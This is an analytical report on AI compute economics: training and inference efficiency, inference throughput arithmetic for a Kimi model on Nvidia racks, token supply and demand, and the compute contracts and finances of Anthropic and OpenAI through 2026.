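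Besides saving compute, some better recipes prevent large training runs from breaking down or running out of memory. Tests on small models can't detect this benefit.

### Reinforcement learning and GPT-5

Since late 2024, developers have put much more effort into post-training, which adjusts a model after it has learned to predict text. In reinforcement learning, one form of post-training, the model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. Models trained this way typically write a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

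Epoch AI estimates that the early reasoning models gained as much on some benchmarks as they would have from 10x more pre-training compute. The measures above don't account for this gain well. Those based on text prediction miss it, and those based on benchmarks include the higher scores but usually leave out the compute used in post-training and the extra compute needed for each answer.

Nobody has measured how the gain from reinforcement learning depends on scale. Forethought thinks it probably grows with scale, because a model has to solve some of the problems before training can reinforce its successes, and small models seem to stop improving earlier. If so, the gain would also depend on enough compute for pre-training.

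GPT-5 is the best-known case of a frontier model that improved on its predecessor with less training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains this with illustrative costs. OpenAI might have spent $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. With new techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could achieve the same performance with only $20 million of pre-training, which would cut the total from $202 million to $22 million.

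Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because it lacked the time and the experiment compute. Testing post-training methods is slower and more expensive on a large model, and good problems for the model to practise on take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Epoch AI's Josh You, who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than an older, smaller Claude model.

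GPT-5 shows that a new method can advance frontier capabilities even as the final training run uses less compute, though OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute was still rising.

Epoch AI also expected the shift to be temporary. Post-training had used so little compute that developers could expand it greatly without making the whole run much larger. By one estimate, they could increase it tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match pre-training after eight months, and tripling it from there would double the compute used in the whole run. OpenAI was also about to receive many more chips. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, although a shortage of good text or practice problems could prevent this.

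OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra a year later. There appears to be no public estimate of its training compute, so the prediction remains untested.

### What the capabilities index can show

The Epoch Capabilities Index has kept rising steadily, by about 14 points a year since September 2024 according to a September 2026 estimate from Epoch AI. This could be a sign that efficiency has become the main source of progress, since one might expect the index to slow down if compute were becoming a tighter limit.

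Unfortunately, the same growth is compatible with many combinations of compute and efficiency. In the equation that Ho and colleagues used, a rise of 0.55 a year means that effective compute grows by a factor of exp(0.55/k). Dividing by the growth in training compute leaves the growth in efficiency. The table does this for the values of k from Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 and for the average:

| Growth in training compute, per year | Efficiency gain if k = 0.20 | If k = 0.168 | If k = 0.12 |
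|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3.9x | 6.6x | 24x |
| 2x | 7.8x | 13x | 49x |
| None | 16x | 26x | 98x |

Every cell produces the same rise in capability. Choosing a row requires knowing the training compute of the newest frontier models, which their developers keep secret. The columns differ even more than the rows, and more years of index data wouldn't help choose between them, because k comes from comparing models that share a training recipe.

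According to Epoch AI, most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than 3x its training compute, a growth rate of under 1.6x a year. Their capabilities still improved quickly. Ho and colleagues found that progress roughly doubled in speed around April 2024, though their test for such changes gave false alarms 38% of the time on simulated data.

This is fairly good evidence that efficiency contributed more than before, at least relative to the compute of the final pre-training run. But some of the apparent gain came from compute that the index doesn't separate out, such as that used for post-training, longer answers and larger models that generate training data. Experiments also used more compute, so the better methods may have depended on it.

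A cleaner test would be to train a model with a 2024 recipe and 2026 amounts of compute, then compare it with frontier models from 2026. The run would be very expensive, and the resulting model probably wouldn't sell.

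## How more output is drawn from the same chips

Developers can also save compute during inference, when they run the finished model for customers. Inference consists of two kinds of work that strain different parts of a chip, and many of the savings come from keeping both parts busy.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

When a request arrives, the chips first process the prompt, a stage called prefill. The whole prompt is available from the start, so they can work on thousands of tokens at once. They store intermediate results for each token in the KV cache. In the second stage, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on those before it, so the chips have to run the model again for every token. The cache saves them from reprocessing the earlier text each time.

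Both stages involve arithmetic and reading from memory. Chips can mostly do the two at once, so Epoch AI takes the slower one as the time for the stage:

time = max(arithmetic time, memory time)

In prefill, when the model processes the prompt, the chips read each parameter once and use it for thousands of tokens, so the arithmetic usually takes longer than the reading. In decode, when the model writes the answer, they read each parameter to produce one token per user, so the reading usually takes longer. A new chip that did arithmetic twice as fast but had the same memory bandwidth (the amount of data it can read per second) would process prompts up to twice as fast but write answers hardly any faster.

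### One rack serving Kimi K2.6

Epoch AI's example is Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The model has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 500 GB. Each second, the rack can do 720 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations and read 576 TB of data. Each user sends an 8,000-token prompt and gets 1,000 tokens back.

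Prefill takes two operations per active parameter for each token:

2 × 32 × 10⁹ × 8,000 ÷ (720 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 0.71 milliseconds per user

Attention, the calculation that relates each token to the earlier ones, brings this to about 1 millisecond. Reading the parameters takes

500 GB ÷ 576 TB per second ≈ 0.87 milliseconds

however many users there are. Prefill is therefore limited by arithmetic at almost any number of users.

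In decode, the rack has to read the parameters again for each of the 1,000 tokens, which takes 868 milliseconds in total. All the users in a batch, the group that the rack serves together, share this cost. The rack also reads each user's own cache. That takes about 35 kilobytes per token of text, or 0.3 GB for an average of 8,500 tokens, and reading it 1,000 times adds about 0.5 milliseconds per user. For a batch of B users, counting both stages,

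memory time ≈ 869 + 0.5B milliseconds

Decode needs less arithmetic than prefill. Epoch AI first calculates it as 0.3 milliseconds per user but later uses 0.5. With the second figure,

arithmetic time ≈ 1.0B + 0.5B = 1.5B milliseconds

The two times are equal when 1.5B = 869 + 0.5B, so the crossover is at about 870 users. With 0.3 milliseconds, it would be at about 1,090.

| Users in the batch | Time to serve the batch | Output of the rack (tokens per second) | Speed for each user (tokens per second) |
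|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 seconds | 109,000 | 1,088 |
| 400 | 1.07 seconds | 374,000 | 935 |
| 870 | 1.31 seconds | 667,000 | 766 |
| 1,740 | 2.61 seconds | 667,000 | 383 |

The table assumes chunked prefill, in which the rack processes pieces of the next users' prompts with the arithmetic capacity that decode leaves idle. If prefill and decode took turns instead, 870 users would need 0.87 seconds of prefill and 1.30 seconds of decode, and the rack would produce only 400,000 tokens per second.

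### What each method saves

Batching saves the most in this example. With 100 users, the rack reads 5 GB of parameters per token it writes, and with 870 users it reads under 0.6 GB. Past the crossover, a larger batch adds no output and makes every user wait longer. Long prompts lower the crossover because the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the prompt's length. Epoch AI estimates the crossover at about 130 users for 25,000-token prompts.

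A mixture of experts reduces arithmetic by switching on only some parts of the model, called experts, for each token. If Kimi K2.6 used all of its trillion parameters for every token, each user would need about 26 milliseconds of arithmetic instead of 1.5, and the rack could produce only about 39,000 tokens per second. The design saves much less reading when the rack serves many users at once. A single user's token needs only about 16 GB of parameters, but different tokens use different experts. Once a batch has about 100 users, it needs nearly all the experts, so the rack reads almost the full 500 GB.

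The whole model also has to stay in memory, and the chips must exchange data constantly because the experts are spread across them. For its newer Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, Moonshot recommends a tightly connected cluster of at least 64 chips, according to R&D World's *China’s Kimi K3 comes close to Fable benchmarks*.

Lower numerical precision reduces both the data that chips must read and the time they spend on arithmetic. At 8 bits per parameter, Kimi K2.6 would take up 1 TB, and a batch of 100 users would get about half as much output as at 4 bits. The gain from 4-bit parameters is smaller in a large batch. If chips do 8-bit arithmetic at half the speed of 4-bit, the rack's maximum at 8 bits would be about 435,000 tokens per second, and 4-bit parameters raise that by about half. They don't speed up attention or shrink the cache, which this example keeps at 8 bits. Rounding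 the parameters too coarsely also makes answers worse. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis checks accuracy when it tests inference systems so that providers can't gain speed by lowering quality.

Kimi K2.6 compresses its KV cache, storing a short summary of each token's keys and values (the numbers that attention uses) instead of the full set. If the cache were ten times as large, reading it would take about 5 microseconds per user, and the rack could never produce more than 200,000 tokens per second, however large the batch. The compression makes attention during decode take three to four times as much arithmetic, so it is worthwhile only while memory is the limit.

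Even a compressed cache takes up about 9.2 GB in a conversation of 262,000 tokens, so the caches of 54 users are as large as the model itself. Each additional user then adds so much data to read from memory that batching saves little.

Speculative decoding uses a small draft model to guess the next few tokens. The main model checks all the guesses in one pass and keeps those that match its own choices. If each pass yields three tokens, the rack needs only 333 passes for 1,000 tokens, and

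memory time ≈ 290 + 0.17B milliseconds

With speculative decoding, the crossover falls to about 220 users. With 100 users, output triples to about 326,000 tokens per second. With 870 users, output doesn't rise, because arithmetic was already the limit and checking wrong guesses uses some of it. Epoch AI puts the overall gain at only 1.6x to 2x, because speculative decoding doesn't speed up prefill.

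These savings therefore don't multiply. Batching, smaller caches and speculative decoding stop adding output once the rack is doing arithmetic as fast as it can. To get more output, the provider then needs lower precision, a model with fewer active parameters, or more chips.

### How close real systems come

To allow for delays and imperfect software, Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same basic design. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per token. That lowers the maximum for a GB200 rack to about 400,000 tokens per second. The crossover also moves up, because there is more delay to spread over the users.

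Nvidia's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a list of benchmark results, gives 486,141 tokens per second for a GB200 rack serving DeepSeek R1. The model and requests differ from those behind Epoch AI's figure, and Nvidia tuned the system for the test, but the result suggests that Epoch AI's figure is about the right size.

Individual users get much lower speeds than the table shows. Moonshot's own service delivered about 35 tokens per second for Kimi K2.6. CoreWeave (2026) reported reaching 205 tokens per second on newer GB300 racks with 4-bit parameters and speculative decoding. Artificial Analysis measured that speed, but the figure doesn't show how many users each rack could serve. A provider can usually speed up answers by processing fewer requests at once.

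Software and networking can matter as much as the chip. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), published by an investment firm, reports that an AMD chip went from 192 to 3,660 tokens per second on the same model between February and May, after three changes to an open-source program. The gain was 19-fold partly because the early software was so poor, so AMD users can't expect another like it.

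Wing also reports measurements of Nvidia's B200 serving DeepSeek R1. Each chip produced 941 tokens per second in an 8-chip server and 4,130 in a 72-chip rack. Nine of these servers have as many chips as the rack, but each server must read the model separately for its own users, while the rack can read it once for all of them.

### Why inference capacity grew faster than compute

Coding agents change the balance between the two stages because they call the model after every step with the same conversation plus a little new text. If the provider has kept the cache, it can skip most of the prefill. In the Kimi example, putting 128,000 tokens through the model's parameters takes about 11 milliseconds of the rack's time, while 1,000 new tokens take 0.09 milliseconds, though attention adds to both. Moonshot's prices for Kimi K3 reflect the saving, at $3 per million tokens of new input and $0.30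 per million tokens of cached input.

SemiAnalysis notes that caches from long conversations fill the HBM, so providers have to move some of them to ordinary DRAM or flash storage and fetch them when the agent returns. Memory size, memory bandwidth and the links between chips therefore matter more for agents than peak arithmetic speed does.

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by estimating how many agent requests each can serve at once. Each request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones to process.

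The agentic capacity of all the AI chips sold grew 4.6x between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, as Li reported in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Peak 8-bit compute grew only 2.6x. The Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) gives a 90% range of 4.2x to 5.1x for the growth in agentic capacity, which reflects uncertainty about how many chips of each type companies shipped.

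Nvidia's Blackwell chips account for most of the difference. By mid-2026 they made up half of the world's peak compute but 73% of its agentic capacity. A GB300 scores eight times as high as an H200 on the index, although its advantage in 8-bit arithmetic is much smaller.

Growth will probably slow, because the next generation of chips brings a smaller gain. Epoch AI expects a chip in Nvidia's Vera Rubin system to have about 2.2 times the agentic capacity of a GB300. Nvidia advertises up to 10 times as much agentic output as Blackwell, but that figure is a best case and is per unit of energy, not per chip. A Rubin chip has no more memory capacity than a GB300, so its gain has to come mainly from faster memory, arithmetic and links.

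Recent sales also point to a slowdown. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier, which is less than the 4.6x growth of the total. If sales keep growing at that rate, the earlier formula for a growing stock gives

1 + 3.3 × (1 − 1/4.6) ≈ 3.6x

for the following year, which would still be faster than the growth in compute.

The index measures what the hardware could do with good software. In a test with Kimi K3, GB300 chips achieved about half the predicted output. If all chips fall short by the same proportion, the growth rate is still right. If software for the newest chips is less mature than software for older chips, actual capacity has grown by less than 4.6x and should catch up later.

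### Supply and demand for tokens

In May 2026, Epoch AI used its model of Kimi K2.6 to estimate how much all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce. The result depends heavily on the length of the prompt:

| Prompt length (tokens) | Capacity at the end of 2025 (output tokens per second) |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

A prompt 16 times as long cuts output 40-fold, mainly because of attention. The last row probably understates output for agents, since Epoch AI treated every request as a single exchange and didn't account for conversations the provider has already cached.

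The estimate leaves out all other AI chips, such as Google's TPUs and older Nvidia models, which together made up about 60% of the world's compute. But it also assumes that every GB200 and GB300 sold was serving customers, with none idle or training models. These errors partly cancel, but nobody knows by how much.

Epoch AI estimated that the around 14 million software engineers who use AI daily would need about 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second if they all matched the heaviest users. The low end is based on Meta, whose 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 1 million output tokens each per day, assuming a typical ratio of prompt to output tokens. The high end is based on Apple, where some software engineers may reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which would buy about 25 million output tokens at Kimi K2.6's price.

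The upper end is largely hypothetical because it uses Apple's spending limit as engineers' actual spending and applies it to people whose employers may never pay that much. The lower end comes from one company, and not all its employees are engineers. But both figures leave out everyone who isn't a software engineer.

The growth rate of demand is uncertain too. Epoch AI's figure of about 10x a year comes from Google's token counts and an estimate for all providers. Heffernan's *Industrialising Intelligence* cites Google announcements in which monthly tokens rose from 480 trillion in May 2025 to over 3.2 quadrillion a year later, an increase of only about 6.7x.

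The average prompt of a coding agent is about 25,000 tokens, according to data that Epoch AI cites from Artificial Analysis and OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. At that length, capacity was 1.5 to 30 times the estimated demand. If demand grows 10x a year and capacity 3.4x, a 1.5-fold surplus disappears in under five months and a 30-fold surplus in a little over three years. If demand grows 6.7x a year instead, these surpluses last seven months and five years, respectively. The proxies make a shortage likely eventually, but they give little indication of when it would start.

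Equal token counts can also represent very different amounts of compute. Much of Google's total probably comes from short search summaries by small models. Agents account for about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, but more than 85% of those come from cached prompts. If a cached token takes a tenth as much compute as a new one, as Moonshot's prices suggest, 100 agent tokens take about as much compute as 24 new ones. A rise in agents' share of use can therefore make token counts grow much faster than the compute used.

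Chip rental prices avoid these problems because they reflect what customers will pay for the hardware itself. New chips normally lower the rent on older ones, so the 30% rise in early 2026 is good evidence that demand was growing faster than supply. But rental prices don't separate demand for inference from demand for training. Rising memory prices may also have contributed to the increase by making new servers more expensive, which lets owners of existing ones charge more.

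### The rebound effect

If providers produce each token with less compute, they can lower its price, and customers will then use more tokens. Economists call this the rebound effect. It may cancel some or all of the saving in compute.

The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose efficiency improves by a factor G and providers cut prices by the same factor. Customers then use G^ε times as many tokens, but each token takes only 1/G as much compute, so total compute use changes by a factor of

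G^(ε − 1)

For a fourfold gain in efficiency, the formula gives:

| Elasticity | Tokens used | Compute used |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2x | 0.5x |
| 1 | 4x | 1x |
| 1.5 | 8x | 2x |

Efficiency therefore increases the demand for chips only if ε is above 1. Below 1, it frees compute for other uses.

When chips are scarce, compute use can't double as it does in the last row. A fourfold efficiency gain lets the same chips produce four times as many tokens. If demand has an elasticity of 1.5, customers will buy that many once the price has fallen by 60%, so providers don't have to cut it by the full 75%. Revenue per chip rises by about 59%, and chip owners can charge more rent. If the elasticity is 0.5, the price would have to fall to a sixteenth of its original level before customers bought four times as many tokens, and revenue per chip would drop to a quarter.

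Rents rose in early 2026 while inference was becoming more efficient, as one would expect if ε is above 1. But models were also getting better, which increases use at any price.

Suppose token use grows 10x in a year while the price falls 5x. If the lower price explains all of the growth, the elasticity is log 10 / log 5, or 1.4. If better models would have tripled use anyway, the lower price explains only 3.3x and the elasticity is 0.75, which would mean that cheaper tokens reduced the need for chips. Measuring the elasticity properly requires a price change without a change in the model, such as when a provider cuts the price of an existing model and its competitors keep their prices the same.

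Agents may have made demand more elastic, because nobody has to read everything they write. According to figures Heffernan cites from the investment firm Menlo Ventures, agent traffic on OpenRouter grew 37-fold between early February and November 2026, while use by people grew fivefold. Menlo has invested in OpenRouter, and one service may not represent the market.

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent output a day in October, 62% more than in September. The October figure is eight times Apple's reported limit. But it uses list prices, which OpenAI's researchers don't pay, so it shows how much they can use rather than how much a customer would buy.

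### Price per token and price per completed task

Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by 9x to 900x a year, depending on the level. It has also found that these prices are falling faster than those of any earlier transformative technology (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

These price cuts don't all come from efficiency. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of what it charges for GPT models as gross profit, while Moonshot sells Kimi K2.6 at close to cost. If competition forced a company to give up a 50% margin, its prices would halve without any saving in compute.

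The price of a fixed capability can fall over time while customers who always want the newest and best model pay more per token. Moonshot charged $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6 and $15 for Kimi K3, which came out a few months later.

A customer who wants a job done cares about a different price:

price per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate

According to an OpenRouter report cited by Nvidia, agent requests use 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chat. Suppose a chat request uses 10,000 tokens at $10 per million, and so costs 10 cents. If the price then falls fivefold, to $2 per million, but the user switches to an agent that needs 150,000 tokens, each attempt costs 30 cents. If 60% of attempts succeed, a completed task costs an average of 50 cents, five times as much as the chat. This average assumes that the customer can recognise failures and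 that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the last.

The comparison is partly unfair because the agent may be doing work that the chat model couldn't do at all. A better success rate also lowers the price of completing a fixed task. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, agents' success rate rose from 12% to about 66%, according to Stanford figures that Heffernan cites. If each attempt costs $1, the price of a completed task falls from $8.33 to $1.52 with no change in the price per token.

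Whether completed tasks are getting cheaper therefore depends on which tasks one compares. The price of a fixed task has probably fallen in most cases, since customers can usually keep using an older or smaller model if the new one costs more. But a lower price per token doesn't guarantee a cheaper task. The Qwen3 model mentioned earlier was more expensive to use than its predecessor because it wrote longer answers, and R&D World found a smaller gap between Kimi K3 and its competitors in the cost of real work than in token prices.

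People now also give agents jobs that take hours and use far more tokens than a question and answer, so the average price per task may be rising even if any given task is getting cheaper. Demand for chips depends on that average and on the number of tasks, so it can keep growing while token prices fall sharply.

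## How large US laboratories respond to scarce compute

Falling token prices have not reduced what the large US laboratories spend on compute. Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The laboratories have dealt with the shortage by signing contracts years ahead, limiting what customers can use, and making their models cheaper to run. Anthropic is the best-documented case because it published a prospectus in October 2026, before selling shares to the public in November. OpenAI filed its prospectus confidentially, so outsiders know less about its contracts.

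### Contracts, plans and working chips

In late 2025 Anthropic's executives realised that the company was running out of compute. According to Muppidi and Huang in *Future in motion*, it has since signed dozens of contracts. Some are with former cryptocurrency miners, who can open data centres sooner because they already have land and power.

On 6 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a deal with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of TPU capacity, starting in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity* reports that the amount in Broadcom's filing was about 3.5 GW, on top of 1 GW already arriving in 2026. Two weeks later Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon's cloud, for up to 5 GW of capacity.

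| Supplier | Operating | Due by the end of 2026 | Contracted or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | over 1 million Trainium2 chips in April 2026 | nearly 1 GW | up to 5 GW, including the 1 GW due in 2026 |
| Google and Broadcom | not disclosed | 1 GW | about 3.5 GW more from 2027 |
| All suppliers | about 1.4 GW at the end of 2025 | over 3.5 GW | about 7 GW in 2027 (a target) |

The two April deals total 8.5 GW, about six times what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. But only about 2 GW from these suppliers was due by the end of 2026, including 1 GW from an earlier Google agreement. The figures in the bottom row are also not firm, because the 1.4 GW comes from OpenAI's memo to its investors and the other two are Anthropic's expectation for 2026 and its aim for 2027.

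If Anthropic doubles its power in 2027, and its chips do 33% to 52% more computing per joule, its compute will grow about 2.7x to 3x. That is much slower than the 5.7x growth of 2025 and close to the 2.5x growth in chip sales.

Anthropic's total commitments for purchases and leases were $900.9 billion on 10 November, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Only $70.7 billion of this falls due in the year to September 2027, and some of the contracts run until 2045. Earlier reports gave totals of $518 billion and $807 billion, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns that these two were calculated on different bases, so the increase between them doesn't measure new orders.

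Some commitments are also firmer than others. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon minimum amounts whether or not it uses their chips. Its deal with SpaceX is worth up to $120.5 billion, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, while Anthropic spent roughly $19 billion in the first nine months of the year. In April, OpenAI told investors that its capacity was an advantage over Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). OpenAI's longer-term plans are less clear. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone want to arrange loans for more than 20 GW of computing equipment through 2028 for several laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but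 this plan is not an order for chips. The first loan was $34.5 billion for a little over 1 GW, so 20 GW would require up to $690 billion at the same price.

Most of the buildings and chips still belong to hyperscalers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent $230 billion on capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*. Analysts expect well over $1 trillion in 2027. Compute is growing more slowly than spending because memory and servers have become more expensive. If equipment prices rose 25% over the year, for example, the companies' spending bought only about 74% more than a year earlier.

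### Custom chips

Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips give laboratories an alternative to Nvidia. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The newer chips are also about 20% more powerful on average, so the total compute shipped doubled.

Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says his company's chips offer high performance at "significantly lower cost". He has a commercial interest in the claim, but it is plausible, since Nvidia charges several times what its chips cost to make. A laboratory that can use several kinds of chip can also bargain harder and is less exposed to one supplier's delays, although it has to adapt its software to each kind.

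Custom chips do much less to relieve the overall shortage, because they compete with Nvidia's for the same memory and packaging. Amazon CEO Andy Jassy said in April that Trainium2 was nearly sold out and that customers had already reserved much of Trainium4, which is due in 2027, according to Hindustan Times.

### Closing products and limiting customers

New contracts take months or years to result in working chips, so when demand for coding agents jumped in early 2026, the laboratories had to ration the compute they already had.

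OpenAI closed its video-generation app, Sora, in March, partly to free compute for coding and business products, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was making "some very tough trades" about projects it could not pursue for lack of compute. Businesses' use of its models through its API, which connects them to other software, grew from 6 billion to 15 billion tokens a minute between October and late March. Sora's closure is only partial evidence of scarcity, because OpenAI might have kept a more profitable app.

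Anthropic kept its products open but limited use during peak hours, from 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. Boris Cherny, who runs its coding tool Claude Code, said the company was prioritizing customers who used its own products and API. Anthropic admitted that rapid growth had made its service less reliable for free users and subscribers, especially at busy times.

Anthropic's API was available 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April, which means it was down for about 23 hours. The 99.99% availability that software companies typically promise would allow 13 minutes. David Hsu, who runs the software company Retool, moved its AI agent to an OpenAI model because of the outages, even though he thought Anthropic's model was better. Some of the outages may have had causes other than a lack of chips.

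Rationing works immediately and doesn't commit a laboratory to anything, but customers like Hsu may not come back. Higher prices would also reduce demand. CoreWeave raised its prices by more than 20% and asked smaller customers to sign three-year contracts instead of one-year contracts. AI laboratories have been more reluctant to raise prices because they are competing for users, although Anthropic did raise some.

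Anthropic could also have given customers a larger part of its compute. Instead, their share of its compute spending fell:

| Anthropic's compute spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free users (at most) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use (at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
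| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

Anthropic spent only about a fifth of the extra $6.6 billion on serving paying customers. It probably expected to earn more in the long run by improving its models, since customers can easily move to a better one. It had also made inference cheaper, so it could serve many more requests without spending proportionally more. But research brings in no revenue until it produces a better model, which it may fail to do.

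### Cheaper models

Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 costs about 25% less than Fable 5 on typical workloads. In November it also promoted Fable 5.2 for its cost and speed. These are the company's own claims, and customers will save only if the cheaper model does their work equally well.

How much compute Anthropic saved is also unclear from its claims, because it attributes the reductions to both lower prices and better efficiency. But it says it kept its margins. If that means the same percentage margin, Anthropic's own cost per task for Opus 5.5 also fell by 40%, and the same chips could do 1/0.6, or 1.67, times as many tasks. At a growth rate of 2.5x a year, chip sales take almost seven months to grow by that much. The best argument for working on efficiency during a shortage is that a laboratory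 can improve its models in months, while a new chip factory takes years.

Even so, savings of this size are too small to replace compute purchases. A 40% cut in the cost of serving paying customers in the first half of 2026 would have saved Anthropic $0.95 billion, or 11% of its compute bill, if use had not increased. But its quarterly compute bill grew from about $5.6 billion in the second quarter to nearly $10 billion in the third. Anthropic also raised its commitment to Google's cloud from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between two versions of its prospectus a week apart.

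The savings may instead have freed compute for larger models. Anthropic's compute is a single pool, so chips that customers no longer need can go to research without a new contract. But nobody outside the company knows how it divides the pool, or how much compute it would have bought without the savings. Customers were waiting for capacity, so some of the saved compute probably went back to serving them.

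In March 2026, Google presented TurboQuant, a method for reducing the memory that AI needs. Memory makers' share prices fell, as some investors expected efficiency to replace memory purchases. The shares soon recovered, and memory prices kept rising.

### Buying too little

Reserving too little compute was expensive for Anthropic in the third quarter. Its revenue rose 47% from the second quarter, to $17.0 billion, but it went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the company mainly blamed $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. The short-term compute made up about half of the quarter's compute bill,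 and Anthropic would have broken even if that short-term compute had cost 11% less.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been wary of spending too much on compute. In December 2025 he accused some rivals of "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks, and he later said Anthropic was spending somewhat less than others. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, argued that Anthropic would suffer for having underestimated demand, and what happened in the third quarter supports his argument.

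Amodei's caution was still reasonable given what he knew. Suppose a laboratory can reserve either 100 or 200 units of compute a year ahead, at $1 each. Each unit it sells to customers brings in $2, and any unit it has to rent at short notice costs $1.50. Its profit depends on demand:

| Units reserved | Customers want 100 | Customers want 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100 | $150 |
| 200 | $0 | $200 |

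A laboratory loses $100 by reserving too much and $50 by reserving too little, so the larger order is better only if the chance of high demand is above two-thirds. If no short-term compute is available at any price, the laboratory with 100 units makes only $100 even when demand is high. Reserving too little then also loses $100, and the threshold falls to one-half. A shortage therefore encourages laboratories to reserve more, which leaves less for everyone else.

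Under a real contract, unlike in this example, a laboratory can use spare chips for research, so they are not a total loss. But it may have to pay for them for five or ten years, which partly offsets that benefit.

### Buying too much

That long commitment is the main financial risk. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that most of Anthropic's compute payments are fixed, while its customers can leave at any time. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's five largest deals with stated amounts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, so revenue would have to grow by half to cover those deals alone.

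At the growth rates of early 2026, that would take only a few months. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between January and August. But Blodget (2026) calculated in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)* that Anthropic's revenue hardly grew between July and September. The figures support him, because Anthropic had reportedly reached annualized revenue of $65 billion by the end of July, barely below its average for the whole quarter.

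A lack of compute could explain the slowdown, since it limits how much Anthropic can sell. It is probably not the whole explanation, because Anthropic's compute spending rose by more than two-thirds in the same quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had become less attractive compared with OpenAI's. If he is right, moving chips from research to customers might have helped sales briefly but hurt them later.

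Debt lets a laboratory order more compute than its revenue can pay for. In the $34.5 billion loan, a company created for the deal borrows the money, buys TPU racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charge 5.75% on the largest protected part, $24 billion, and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without protection. At 8.5%, interest on the $24 billion would cost another $660 million a year. Broadcom's promise is worth somewhat less than that, because the protected lenders also have first claim on the money.

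Google supports $15.2 billion of loans for data centres with 1.43 GW of computing capacity. The loans come to about $11 billion per gigawatt for the buildings, while the chips inside cost more than $30 billion per gigawatt.

These guarantees make borrowing cheaper, but they concentrate the risk. AMD, Broadcom, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC also bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares alongside the public offering. If demand for AI fell sharply, some of these suppliers would lose sales, lose money on those shares and have to cover unpaid debts at the same time.

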